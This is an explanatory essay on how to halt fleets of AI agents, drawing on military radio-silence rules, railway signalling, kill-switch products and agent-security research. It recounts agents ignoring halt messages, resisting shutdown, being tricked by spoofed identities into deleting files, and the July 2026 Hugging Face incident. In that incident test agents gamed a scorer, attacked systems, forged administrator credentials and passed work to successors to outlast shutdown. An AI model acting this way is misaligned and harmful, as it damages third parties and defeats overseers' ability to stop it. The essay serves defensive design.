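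### Why silent stations do not challenge suspicious messages

At 03:00, while the squadron is under electronic silence, Birch's operator hears a voice claiming to be Ash. The voice orders Birch to report its position but gives no codeword or authentication. If the squadron were not under silence, the operator would challenge the other station and give it a limited time to respond. The manual suggests 30 seconds. After three wrong answers, Birch would ignore the station. If the station answered correctly, it would normally challenge Birch in return.

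Birch must do none of this during electronic silence. Under the manual, a station must "on no account" break silence to ask for authentication from a caller that has not given the proper codeword or authenticated itself. An enemy direction finder can take Birch's bearing from the words "please authenticate" as well as from a full report, so the challenge would help the enemy even if the impostor then failed it.

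Stations must not break silence solely to respond to a challenge, because an enemy could send a false one to make them transmit and reveal their location. The manual warns more generally about fake calls made only to provoke an answer, particularly during radio silence. In effect, stations under silence cannot use any authentication method that requires a reply. Each message must include its own authentication, and stations disregard any that does not.

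Genuine orders will sometimes fail this test. If Ash has lost its code tables in a fire, or static has covered the authentication, Birch will ignore its own commander. Armed forces accept that risk so that the enemy can't easily find the ship. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much harm silence does. A ship that can carry on with its existing orders usually loses little by staying silent, but if the missed message was a warning of an attack, Birch might have been safer answering.

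### Lifting the silence and checking the net

To lift radio silence by voice, the control station calls the net and sends SILENCE LIFTED, the time, its authentication and OUT. It can use a codeword or nickname instead if the instructions provide for one. The control station lifts emergency silence in much the same way, and can lift it for one frequency while leaving others silent.

The manual's examples send this message only once, while an order for emergency silence goes out twice. The manual gives no reason, but the difference makes sense because a station that misses the order to go silent keeps transmitting and endangers itself and others, while one that misses the order lifting the silence only stays quiet longer than necessary. A false order to lift silence could bring a whole squadron onto the air at once, so the sender has to prove its identity, just as it would when imposing silence.

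In the British Army, the control station transmits the order to lift radio silence, but only on the authority of the headquarters that imposed the silence. Suppose a brigade headquarters silences all its battalions before an attack. A battalion headquarters controls its own net, but it may not lift the brigade's silence even if it thinks the danger has passed. The rule makes sense because the brigade might be hiding something the battalion doesn't know about, such as a second column on another road.

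The rule is less helpful if the brigade headquarters is destroyed. Its successor would presumably inherit the authority to lift the silence, but a battalion under silence cannot easily learn who that is. Whoever writes an order for electronic silence under the allied rules can avoid this problem by naming a second person who may lift it, or an event that ends it.

ACP 125(G) warns against indiscriminate use of the radio after radio silence is lifted, and limits on the power or length of transmissions may still apply.

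After radio silence ends, the control station must consider whether to re-establish communications with a radio check. During the silence, it could not tell whether a station was obeying the order or had lost contact because a battery ran down, an operator knocked the tuning dial, or a ship sank. In a check, the control station calls and asks for a report on its signal. In the Coast Guard's version, the other station answers ROGER if it hears well, and describes the signal's strength and clarity only if it has trouble. On an unencrypted net, stations must also authenticate when they resume contact after a period of silence, because another station could be posing as one of them.

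The check is optional, probably because it undoes some of the benefit of the silence. One call and six answers on the manual's sample net would let an eavesdropper count the stations and try to take a bearing on each. A control station that expects to need everyone within minutes will want the check anyway. If it has no urgent orders to send, it can wait for ordinary traffic to show which stations are still there, but it may then discover a dead radio only when it needs an answer.

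## How a halt order would reach every agent

An order for radio silence reaches every set tuned to the frequency, but AI agents share no such channel. To halt a fleet, someone has to know which agents are running, find a route to each one, and get the order to the software that runs it as well as to the model. Unlike warships under radio silence, halted agents aren't hiding from anyone, so they can acknowledge the order.

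### From a radio order to a message for software

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a format for such a message. The Recuse Signal is a line of text that a server adds to its normal output. It consists of a fixed marker, a version number, the word "halt", and fields such as the reason, scope, identifier and expiry time. Software that cannot interpret a signal must treat it as a refusal of access. The listed fields don't include a signature, because the signal is meant as a request to cooperative agents and not as a security measure.

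An order that operators could rely on would need counterparts to all the parts of the military order for emergency silence.

| Part of the radio order | Counterpart for agents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Identifiers of particular agents, or the name of a group | A register of running agents |
| Scope | One session, one customer's agents, one tool, one model version or the whole fleet | Labels that every harness interprets in the same way |
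| Time | Time of issue and a serial number | A record in each harness of the last number it accepted |
| Authentication | A digital signature | A well-guarded secret key, and the matching public key in every harness |
| Repetition | Resending until the harness acknowledges | Acknowledgements, and preferably a second route |
| Relay | A duty to pass the order to sub-agents | A current list of each agent's sub-agents |

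A digital signature is a number that software computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Unlike a military codeword, a signature fits only one message, so an attacker who copies the signature from an order to halt "pricing agents" cannot use it on an order to halt "all agents".

The attacker can still record a whole halt order on Monday and resend it on Thursday, though, and its signature will still be valid. Serial numbers solve most of this problem, because a harness can ignore any order whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. An agent that started on Wednesday may have no earlier number to compare, so it must fetch the current one before it begins work.

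A time limit on the message is a weaker protection against replayed orders. If an order is valid for five minutes and an agent loses its connection for ten, the agent should still halt when it reconnects, although the message has expired. Designers therefore have to set the length of the halt separately from the time limit on the message, and make reconnecting agents check their current status. Replaying an order that lifts a halt would be worse than replaying a halt order, because it could release agents during a later emergency. Each order lifting a halt should therefore include the serial number of the halt it ends.

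The scope of a halt order is hard to define because agents can work for more than one party. If the wholesaler's supplier-comparing sub-agent also does jobs for a sister company, a halt that stops it completely interrupts work the sister company still wants. If the halt doesn't stop it completely, the sub-agent might finish the wholesaler's job using the sister company's permission. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) would let a shared agent continue only after its software had explicitly switched it to a permission that did not depend on the withdrawn one. *VERA* (2026), a related design for agents that work across companies, also tries to keep an agent running if someone else has validly authorised it.

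### Registers and identifiers of agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose giving each agent instance an identifier. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history, memory and tools. They compare the identifiers to the process numbers that let an operating system stop one program without stopping the others. Identifying each instance matters because thousands may use the same model while only one misbehaves. An identifier could also link sub-agents to the agent that started them, which login tokens for individual services cannot do. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because they change and several users can share one.

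Chan and colleagues leave open whether anyone should keep a registry of these identifiers. They also warn that attackers could use identifiers to find valuable agents and plant malicious instructions on websites those agents visit. A complete registry would help such an attacker as well as the person ordering a halt.

Companies can already keep their own registers of agents. Okta's *Update AI agents*, a help page for its identity management software, explains how to record an agent's owners and the resources it connects to. Administrators cannot delete an agent in the software if it was imported from another provider's application. The company knows from the register that such an agent exists, but may have to go to the provider to remove it.

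No universal register lists agents from different companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way for vendors to trace an agent to its owner without a register, using distinctive pieces of content called canaries. This would help after an agent has harmed a stranger's system, but it is probably too slow for halting a fleet.

A register also has to be current. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), each agent sends a signal, called a heartbeat, at an interval it declares when it registers. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable. The margin allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. With a heartbeat every minute, the register can be wrong for two and a half minutes. An agent marked as unreachable may also still be running, and may still reach the bank after losing contact with the register.

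Chan and colleagues describe another approach, which doesn't require a list. A service such as a payment company could give agents separate access, called an agent channel, and close it in an emergency without interrupting human customers. The channel is the closest equivalent to a shared radio frequency because closing it affects every agent that uses it, though not agents that log in through the ordinary website. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that it might become too late to steer agents into separate channels once they were good at using human ones.

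### Relay to sub-agents

The simplest way for a halt order to reach sub-agents is through the agents that started them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this recursive shutdown, in which a lead agent that shuts down signals its sub-agents to do the same. AEGIS, a draft specification for governing agents, similarly requires that when an agent loses its authority, its sub-agents lose any authority it gave them but keep what they received from others.

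Published guidance on risk pays less attention to this. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity released its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. As PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises it, the profile asks for the following:

- automatic emergency shutdown when an agent goes beyond its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold;
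- a manual method as a last resort;
- protocols that use the severity of the problem to choose between partial and complete shutdown;
- safeguards against agents that try to circumvent a shutdown;
- an investigation of the cause, and any necessary repairs, before reactivation.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that the profile treats shutdown as applying to a single entity. An agent may already have given other agents tasks and keys, and "killing the parent does not recall the children". The objection is sound, though the paper is also promoting a rival list of controls.

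Relay also increases the average number of agents that miss the order. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost and the operator contacts all 21 agents in the earlier tree directly, an average of 0.21 agents will miss the order. If the operator contacts only the first agent and relies on relay, the average rises to about 0.56, because the order must pass through three steps to reach the 16 agents on the lowest level, and a loss near the top cuts off everyone below.

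An operator with a good register can send the order directly and also require relay, so that each method covers some of the other's gaps. The harness should do the relaying, and must finish before it exits. It should also stop starting new sub-agents before it reads the list of existing ones. Otherwise it could start one just after reading the list, and that sub-agent would not be told to halt. Zhu and Wang's procedure begins similarly, by blocking new permissions under the authority being withdrawn.

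Sub-agents can also stop if their parent disappears. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design by Saurabh Deochake in which a sub-agent's credentials work only while it receives regular proof that its parent is still running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests time limits for orphaned agents. It also suggests capping how many sub-agents can run at once, which limits the damage if some keep running.

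### Pushed messages, status flags and leases

An operator can send each agent a halt message. Alternatively, each agent can check a status flag, such as a database entry set to "run" or "halt", before every step. A third method is to give each agent a lease, which lets it run for a fixed time. The operator renews the leases to keep the agents running and stops renewing them to halt the fleet.

A pushed message is fast, but whether it stops an agent depends on what receives it. Munirathinam gave agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the harmless job of checking a server's health, then sent a halt after their first or second command. In 20 trials the halt appeared at the end of a command's output, and no agent mentioned it. In another 20 it appeared as a message in the conversation, and every agent mentioned it but carried on. All 40 finished the job, running about 2.5 more commands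 on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials on the same setup. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. When Munirathinam instead had the harness end the loop as soon as it detected the halt marker, all 120 trials stopped, across six models.

A model's promise to stop is not reliable either. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents access to email and chat and then tried to mislead them. After a researcher pressed one agent to leave a chat server, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it replied again whenever someone new spoke to it, because it had no way to block incoming messages or stop its own processing.

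With a status flag, the operator doesn't need to find every agent because each agent checks the flag itself, but agents may learn of a halt late. Large systems often keep copies of a flag in several places to reduce the load, and a copy may be out of date. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent registries, therefore recommends that the result of a check include its source, when it was observed and how fresh it is. An operator can also change the flag just after an agent has checked it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) concludes that the service receiving the request must check the agent's authority again at the moment it carries out the action.

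Leases are slower still, but they work without a message. Suppose a pushed message takes 2 seconds to arrive, copies of the flag can be 30 seconds old, and a lease lasts 300 seconds. The harness reacts only between steps, and the longest step takes 120 seconds.

| Method | Longest time to stop when the network works | When the agent loses its connection to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed message | 2 + 120 = 122 seconds | No limit |
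| Status flag | 30 + 120 = 150 seconds | No limit if agents may continue without an answer; 150 seconds if they may not |
| Lease | 300 + 120 = 420 seconds | 420 seconds |

The lease figure assumes the agent renewed just before the operator decided to halt, then started its longest step just before the lease ran out. If the services the agent uses check the lease themselves, the last possible action comes at 300 seconds, plus any difference between their clocks.

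Shorter leases reduce the delay but create more traffic. If 1,200 agents renew halfway through a 300-second lease, the server handles 8 renewals a second. With a 10-second lease it handles 240, and any network fault longer than a few seconds would start to halt agents.

In some products, access tokens act as leases that buyers may overlook. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for a commercial agent gateway, describes revoking an agent as a "permanent kill switch", but tokens the agent already holds stay valid until they expire. If tokens last an hour, the agent can keep using them for up to an hour after it is revoked.

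Using all three is probably most sensible. A pushed message stops most agents within a couple of minutes, a flag stops those that missed the message, and a lease limits how long unreachable agents can keep running.

### What an acknowledgement proves

An agent's reply to a halt order shows that the order arrived, but not that the work has ended. Zhu and Wang point out that two common standards, MCP (which connects models to tools) and A2A (Google's protocol for messages between agents), treat cancellation as cooperative. In their example, an agent has already queued a job and reserved something with a supplier. The operator then receives confirmation that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, but a worker on another computer can still take the job from the queue and complete the purchase.

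They built a small set of tests for this kind of late action. Two runs that relied only on cancellation let the action through, and so did one that only withdrew the authority at its source. Two runs that also had a barrier at the service receiving the action blocked it.

Zhu and Wang's system reports one of three results: finished, not finished or indeterminate. Missing evidence counts as indeterminate, and waiting longer does not change the result to finished. An operator halting 1,200 agents could use the same rule. If 1,150 harnesses confirm that their agents have stopped, the status of the other 50 agents remains unknown until someone checks them, however long they have been silent.

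### Why a second broadcast may miss the same agents

If each agent in a fleet of 1,200, about as many as in OpenAI's July 2026 test, has a 1% chance of missing a broadcast, one broadcast misses 12 agents on average. If a second broadcast fails independently of the first, the chance that an agent misses both is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The average number of agents missed falls to 0.12, and the chance that the order reaches every agent is 89%, compared with about six in a million for a single broadcast.

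The calculation holds only if each agent's chance of missing one broadcast is independent of whether it missed the last. Suppose that 6 of the 12 agents missed the first broadcast because they were not on the register, and the other 6 because of random network errors. A second broadcast will probably reach the 6 that had network errors but not the 6 missing from the register. About 6 agents would then still be running, 50 times the calculated number, and even a tenth broadcast would not reach them.

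Repeating a halt order won't overcome many failures, such as when agents share a faulty software version, an expired public key or a broken network link. Similarly, repeating a radio order helps when a burst of static blocked it, but not when a station is tuned to the wrong frequency.

Checks by several agents can share a weakness too. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents refused to believe it, and one praised their agreement as "good redundancy". But both had checked the claim by asking that same chat account, so if the email had been true, the impostor could have reassured them both.

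A second route helps most when it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first. After a broadcast that uses the register, for example, the payment company might close its agent channel, which would affect registered and unregistered agents alike. A lease is also fairly independent of a broadcast, since the operator does not need to find the agent. But if a programmer left the lease check out of one version of the harness, every agent running that version would ignore the lease.

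### The railway detonator and stopping by default

Perez describes a rule for what to do when no message comes. In 1898, if a train on the Metropolitan Railway in London stopped on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. He clipped small explosive charges called detonators to the rail, one at a quarter of a mile, one at half a mile, and three at the end of his walk. The next train's wheels set them off, and its driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously.

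Under Rule 86, a driver who heard the explosion but saw no further signal had to treat the absence of a signal as a danger signal. This made the system safe even if the guard was injured or out of sight, because the driver didn't have to guess what the missing signal meant.

Leases apply the same principle more strictly. A driver who had heard no detonator could carry on at normal speed, but an agent whose lease runs out must stop even if nobody has warned it. Perez notes a similar arrangement in chemical plants, where a loss of power or signal commonly puts the process into a safe state.

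The drawback is that a network fault can halt a healthy fleet. Suppose the renewal server for 1,200 agents fails for ten minutes. If agents hold 300-second leases and renew them halfway through, each has between 150 and 300 seconds left when the server fails. Each agent then loses just over six minutes of work on average, for a total of 125 hours across the fleet. An attacker who can block renewals can cause the same stoppage without forging a halt order. If stopping is harmful, as with the pricing agent that left its absurd prices online, the fault causes that harm across the whole fleet at once.

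Operators can reduce this cost in several ways:

- Longer leases let agents continue through short faults, but also let a dangerous agent run longer.
- Several renewal servers in different places make a total failure less likely. Each must learn of a halt promptly, or an agent could renew from a server that had not.
- Different agents can have different leases, perhaps one minute for an agent that makes payments and an hour for one that sorts documents.
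- An expired lease can restrict an agent to harmless actions, such as reading files, instead of stopping it completely.

Another option, closer to the railway rule, is to let agents run without a lease until they receive a warning. An agent that received one would have to obtain an explicit all-clear within, say, 60 seconds or stop. A network fault would then stop only agents that had already received a warning. But an agent that missed the warning would keep running. A train could hardly miss a detonator, because the guard had fixed it to the rail ahead. The equivalent for agents would be to attach the warning to something they cannot avoid, such as the payment service's reply to their next request, and to have the harness check for it.

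### False orders and the *Agents of Chaos* case

An agent that halts too readily is also a problem. In one *Agents of Chaos* experiment, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused to cooperate.

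The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. The agent judged the researcher's identity mainly from the display name and tone, made no further checks, and accepted an order it should have rejected. According to the study's summary, it complied with a request to shut down the system, deleted files and handed over administrative access, though one screenshot caption describes it only as beginning to prepare the shutdown.

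Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's standing instructions. They acknowledge that this works only on Discord and that other platforms may not have a reliable equivalent. A signed order would be a more general solution, provided the harness checks the signature. If the model checks it instead, a stranger might persuade it to skip the check.

False orders can also come from other agents. In another experiment, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a "security test day", on which the agent was to make other agents shut down. The agent tried, sending at least one of them a manipulative email. If agents trusted halt orders just because other agents relayed them, one compromised agent could halt many. Each relayed order should therefore carry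 the original signature, so that even the last sub-agent to receive it can check who issued it.

The agents resisted some of the attacks. One refused to publish a fake "system broadcast" containing hidden instructions for other agents, and it ignored text disguised as administrator commands. However, the researchers ran individual cases rather than large trials, and they warn that several people had failed with the display-name trick before one succeeded.

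### Whether a stop should need weaker proof than a lift

One argument for accepting weaker proof for a stop is that a false stop usually wastes some time, while ignoring a genuine one could be disastrous. The Metropolitan Railway took this view in Rule 84, which allowed engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to give a danger signal, and all of them had to carry detonators on duty. Ships also stop transmitting when they hear a distress call, without checking that it is real.

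Let *p* be the chance that an unverified order is genuine, *H* the harm from ignoring a genuine order, and *C* the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying does less expected harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). If obeying a false order costs $1,000 and ignoring a genuine one costs $49,000, an operator should obey any order with more than a 2% chance of being genuine. If the agents dispatch ambulances and the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%.

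But *p*, the chance that an order is genuine, depends on the rule. Once attackers learn that a fleet stops for almost anyone, they send more false orders, and *p* falls. Railways have this problem even though passengers gain little by stopping a train. Perez reports that one British operator, Greater Anglia, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Someone planning a theft would have a much stronger reason to halt a bank's fraud-detection agents. Armed forces face enemies with strong reasons to send false orders, and their emergency procedure requires authentication both to impose silence and to lift it.

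Speed is also a weaker reason to skip authentication for software than for people. A radio operator under pressure may fumble with a code table, but a harness can check a signature in a fraction of a second. The main obstacle is that the person who notices the danger may not have a key to sign the order. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes hardware-held keys for agents and mandates of limited scope signed by a human. The proposal is meant to control what agents may do, but a company could give its night staff similar devices for signing halt orders.

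A reasonable compromise is to require stronger proof of authority for larger or longer halts. Any logged-in employee could pause one agent for ten minutes. A halt of the whole fleet, or one without an end time, would need a signature from someone on a short list. The company would also have to limit repeated pauses, or an attacker with one stolen password could keep an agent stopped all day. An order to lift a halt should always need the stronger proof, since a forged one would restart the agents while the danger may still be present.

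With leases, an operator halts agents by no longer renewing them. This requires no signed message, so a lost signing key cannot prevent the halt. Renewals do need protection, because an attacker who forged one could keep an agent running after its operator had tried to stop it.

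## How a halt is enforced on agents that do not comply

A control station cannot force anyone to be quiet. Radio silence works because trained and usually licensed operators obey the order, and because a national authority or a commanding officer can punish those who don't. The punishment comes afterwards, so it may deter an operator but cannot cut off a transmission.

An AI model has no licence that can be revoked. Penalties can influence the company that runs the agents, but the agents may act for days before anyone there notices. Perez notes that Volkswagen's managers and engineers were behind the scheme to cheat in emissions tests of its diesel cars. But some AI models have themselves resisted shutdown in tests, although such tests do not show how common this is in ordinary use.

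Theorists had predicted this resistance. An agent can usually do more towards its goal, whatever that is, while running than after a shutdown, so a strongly goal-directed agent has a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody intended it to. Benavoli and colleagues, whose proof Perez summarises, conclude that the designer must rank the stop command above every other objective, so that no reward can outweigh it. A fixed penalty for disobedience is not enough. If the designer deducts 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command, the agent still gains by ignoring it to finish a task worth 1,500 points, and a bigger penalty only raises the reward at which the agent gains by disobeying.

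The proof concerns idealised agents that maximise a score, which language models resemble only loosely. Even for those agents, the ranking works only if the surrounding system can bring them to a safe state. Perez concludes that since nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, control has to come from limits on what it can do and from outside measures that don't need its cooperation.

### Five places to stop an agent

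Each of the following measures works whatever the model outputs, but leaves something running.

| What someone stops | Who controls it | How soon it takes effect | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | The company that serves the model | At the next call to the model, or in the middle of an answer if the company ends the process | The harness, programs the agent has already started, and agents that use another model |
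| The session | Whoever runs the harness | After the current step, or immediately if they destroy the machine the harness runs on | Other sessions, sub-agents and queued jobs |
| Credentials | The service that issued them, or the company that owns the account | At the next request if the service checks every time, otherwise when the token expires | The model, and its access to any account it can reach another way |
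| Tools and network connections | Whoever runs the gateway, or the owner of the service | At the next request | The model, and its actions anywhere still open to it |
| Computing power | The cloud provider or data centre owner | As soon as the machine shuts down | Anything on other machines |

Suppose the wholesaler's stock agent has rented a small server and put a program on it that orders 500 boxes from a supplier every midnight. The program doesn't need a model, so it will keep ordering boxes even if the model developer refuses the agent's calls or someone ends the agent's session. If the supplier closes the wholesaler's account, the orders stop, but the agent can still email a different supplier. A block at the wholesaler's gateway stops the email but not the server's orders, which go directly to the supplier. Shutting down the server ends the program, but the agent might rent another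 if its session is still running.

The manager therefore needs several of these measures. Closing the accounts and network connections first usually makes sense, because this limits the damage while staff look for everything the agent started. None of the measures will recover the money for boxes the supplier has already shipped.

Each measure can also stop more than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Similarly, a cloud provider that shuts down a shared machine stops every customer's work on it.

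### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which is meant to make halts more precise. The company says that on most platforms the only way to halt an agent is to shut down the runtime, the shared software environment in which agents run. This takes several minutes and disconnects every healthy agent there.

An operator using Agent Kill Switch can choose among four scopes:

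- a single request, when one call has gone wrong;
- a session, when the trouble is confined to one conversation;
- an agent instance, when the agent keeps misbehaving;
- a tenant, meaning a customer's whole account, in a serious emergency.

The product works through model proxies, gateways that carry the agents' calls to models. Once an operator quarantines an agent, every proxy refuses its traffic and neighbouring agents reject its requests. MuleSoft says the agent can't get around this by retrying or switching to another proxy. In this product, a "hard stop" cuts off traffic immediately, whereas Perez uses the phrase for revoking an agent's identity and authorisations, so a buyer should check which of the two it is getting.

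Blocking an agent's credentials and blocking its traffic can have different results. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the product blocks the credentials an agent needs, whereas MuleSoft describes it as blocking traffic. If it blocks only traffic, the agent's credentials still work for any request that doesn't pass through a proxy, such as an order from the stock agent's rented server. MuleSoft says its kill order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but its description includes no test of this.

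The product also records who intervened, when, at what scope, and what the intervention affected. The records form a hash chain, in which each entry contains a number computed from the one before, so altering an old entry leaves a mismatch. This protects the account of what the operator did, but it doesn't prove that everything the agent had started stopped.

MuleSoft recommends that customers decide in advance what a soft stop and a hard stop mean for each critical agent, and practise both on an agent that isn't in live use. This is good advice with any product, because the rehearsal may reveal routes that bypass the gateway.

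### Chips that need a licence to run

A more drastic proposal is to put the control in the hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. According to Axios's summary, withholding the licence would cut off the computing power an AI system needs. Versions of the technology already exist, but manufacturers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also need to agree that all such chips should have the mechanism.

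An operating licence would work much like a lease, except that the chip rather than the harness would check it. Its length would involve the same trade-off on a larger scale. A 30-day licence that the issuer could not revoke early might leave a dangerous system running for weeks, but if licences lasted only a few minutes, a fault at the issuer could shut down data centres around the world.

Withholding a chip's licence also can't target a single agent. The same chip may handle requests from thousands of customers, so it would be absurd to stop the wholesaler's pricing agent this way. The method is better suited to an emergency in which someone has lost control of a whole data centre, or is running a dangerous model there and refuses to stop. Even then, the issuer would need to know which chips were involved. Chips sold without the mechanism would keep working, and might become more valuable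 to anyone who wanted to avoid it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows several of these measures in use. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with reduced safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on a six-day examination of the records at OpenAI's offices. It concludes that the agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's September report, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes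 the incident as the most severe activity of this kind that the company had identified from its models.

The attack and the response took most of the month.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | At about 01:30, a large share of the agents on the message board stop running at the same time |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
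| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using the family of research models behind most of the attack |
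| 29 | OpenAI finds another version from the same family and shuts it down |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company stopped the intrusion. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged it. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face also used AI to work out what the intruders had done, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Safeguards that can't distinguish a defender from an attacker can slow down the people trying to halt the agents. Hugging Face advises others to have a suitable model ready beforehand.

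The lockout by Hugging Face, the victim, only partly explains why the attack stopped. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had ended more than a day earlier, and activity on the message board had already fallen a long way before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the earlier agents, since so many ended together, but the cause is unclear.

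The lockout also cut off the agents' access but left them running. One agent attributed the errors to an overloaded service in its written reasoning and concluded that it should wait. Another posted on the message board that a credential no longer worked. Over the next six days, agents in OpenAI's tests turned to the company's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

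### Why partial stops did not last

OpenAI had already partly halted its agents before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), heavy use by agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped an earlier message board. They then resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents had created a new board. Another team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the server without realising that they also needed to change what the agents could do.

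Revoking credentials had a similar weakness. On 19 July, agents based on another research model recovered a signing key left behind by earlier agents and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking stolen credentials one at a time does little good if an agent holds the key that makes new ones. Responders need to replace the key and clear the places where agents may have stored copies.

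Stopping one agent may not stop its work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that started the message board passed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger computing budget. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents had set up automatic triggers to send information to the others after their own runs finished. Stopping the coordinators may be more effective, since the attack wound down after they ended on 12 July. But by then the agents had also failed to find much that would help them cheat, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

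When OpenAI finally acted against the whole group, it used several measures together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that in the first hours of 20 July, responders:

- shut down six software containers that agents had created;
- disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages;
- removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

Later that day they blocked the test from running at all and sharply reduced the research systems' network access. It still took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, to find the last version of the model. OpenAI owned the models, the harnesses and the test, so a company whose agents come from several suppliers would probably need longer.

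### The agents' own orders to wait

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also ordered each other to stop, and had developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared systems. In one case, an agent asked the others to hold while it prepared the next step, and the other agents' reasoning shows them waiting for permission to continue. In another, an agent complained that its neighbours had ignored its requests to pause.

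This was a crude version of a radio net under a control station, and it had the false messages common on such nets. Agents impersonated one another, and the group eventually devised a way to sign its messages. Before that, a convincing message was often enough to get an agent to act. One agent had paused because it concluded that an action was unauthorised. Another then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

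These models sometimes responded to an order to wait, even from a stranger, but they could respond just as readily to a stranger who told them to carry on. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### Halting agents whose operator is unknown

Carrow Coastguard could silence boats it couldn't identify by calling ALL STATIONS on channel 16. Hugging Face had no way to do this. It could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it couldn't send a halt order to their harnesses because it didn't know who ran them. It suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

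OpenAI had the opposite problem, since it could stop the agents but didn't know what they were doing. On 17 July, staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact about the attack, but neither side knew that the attacker was OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the lockout, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

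A service under attack needs ways to stop agents without first finding their operator. Closing accounts, revoking credentials and blocking connections all work against an unknown attacker. Other companies whose systems the agents pass through can also help. Hugging Face asked Modal, a cloud provider, to shut the agents out of a customer's environment they had taken over, which Modal could do without knowing who had sent them.

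Tracing the operator is still urgent, because the agents can move on to another target until someone finds the source. The identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose would speed this up if the agents carried them, but agents that have escaped their operator's controls might not. In this case, the same passwords, server name and outside account had turned up in both investigations, which confirmed the source. A victim could send such details confidentially to the major AI developers within hours and ask each to search its own records. Developers could also search without waiting for a request. When OpenAI heard of the attack, it asked whether its data was safe. With hindsight, it should also have asked whether the attacker was one of its own agents, since it was running thousands of them on hacking tasks that week.

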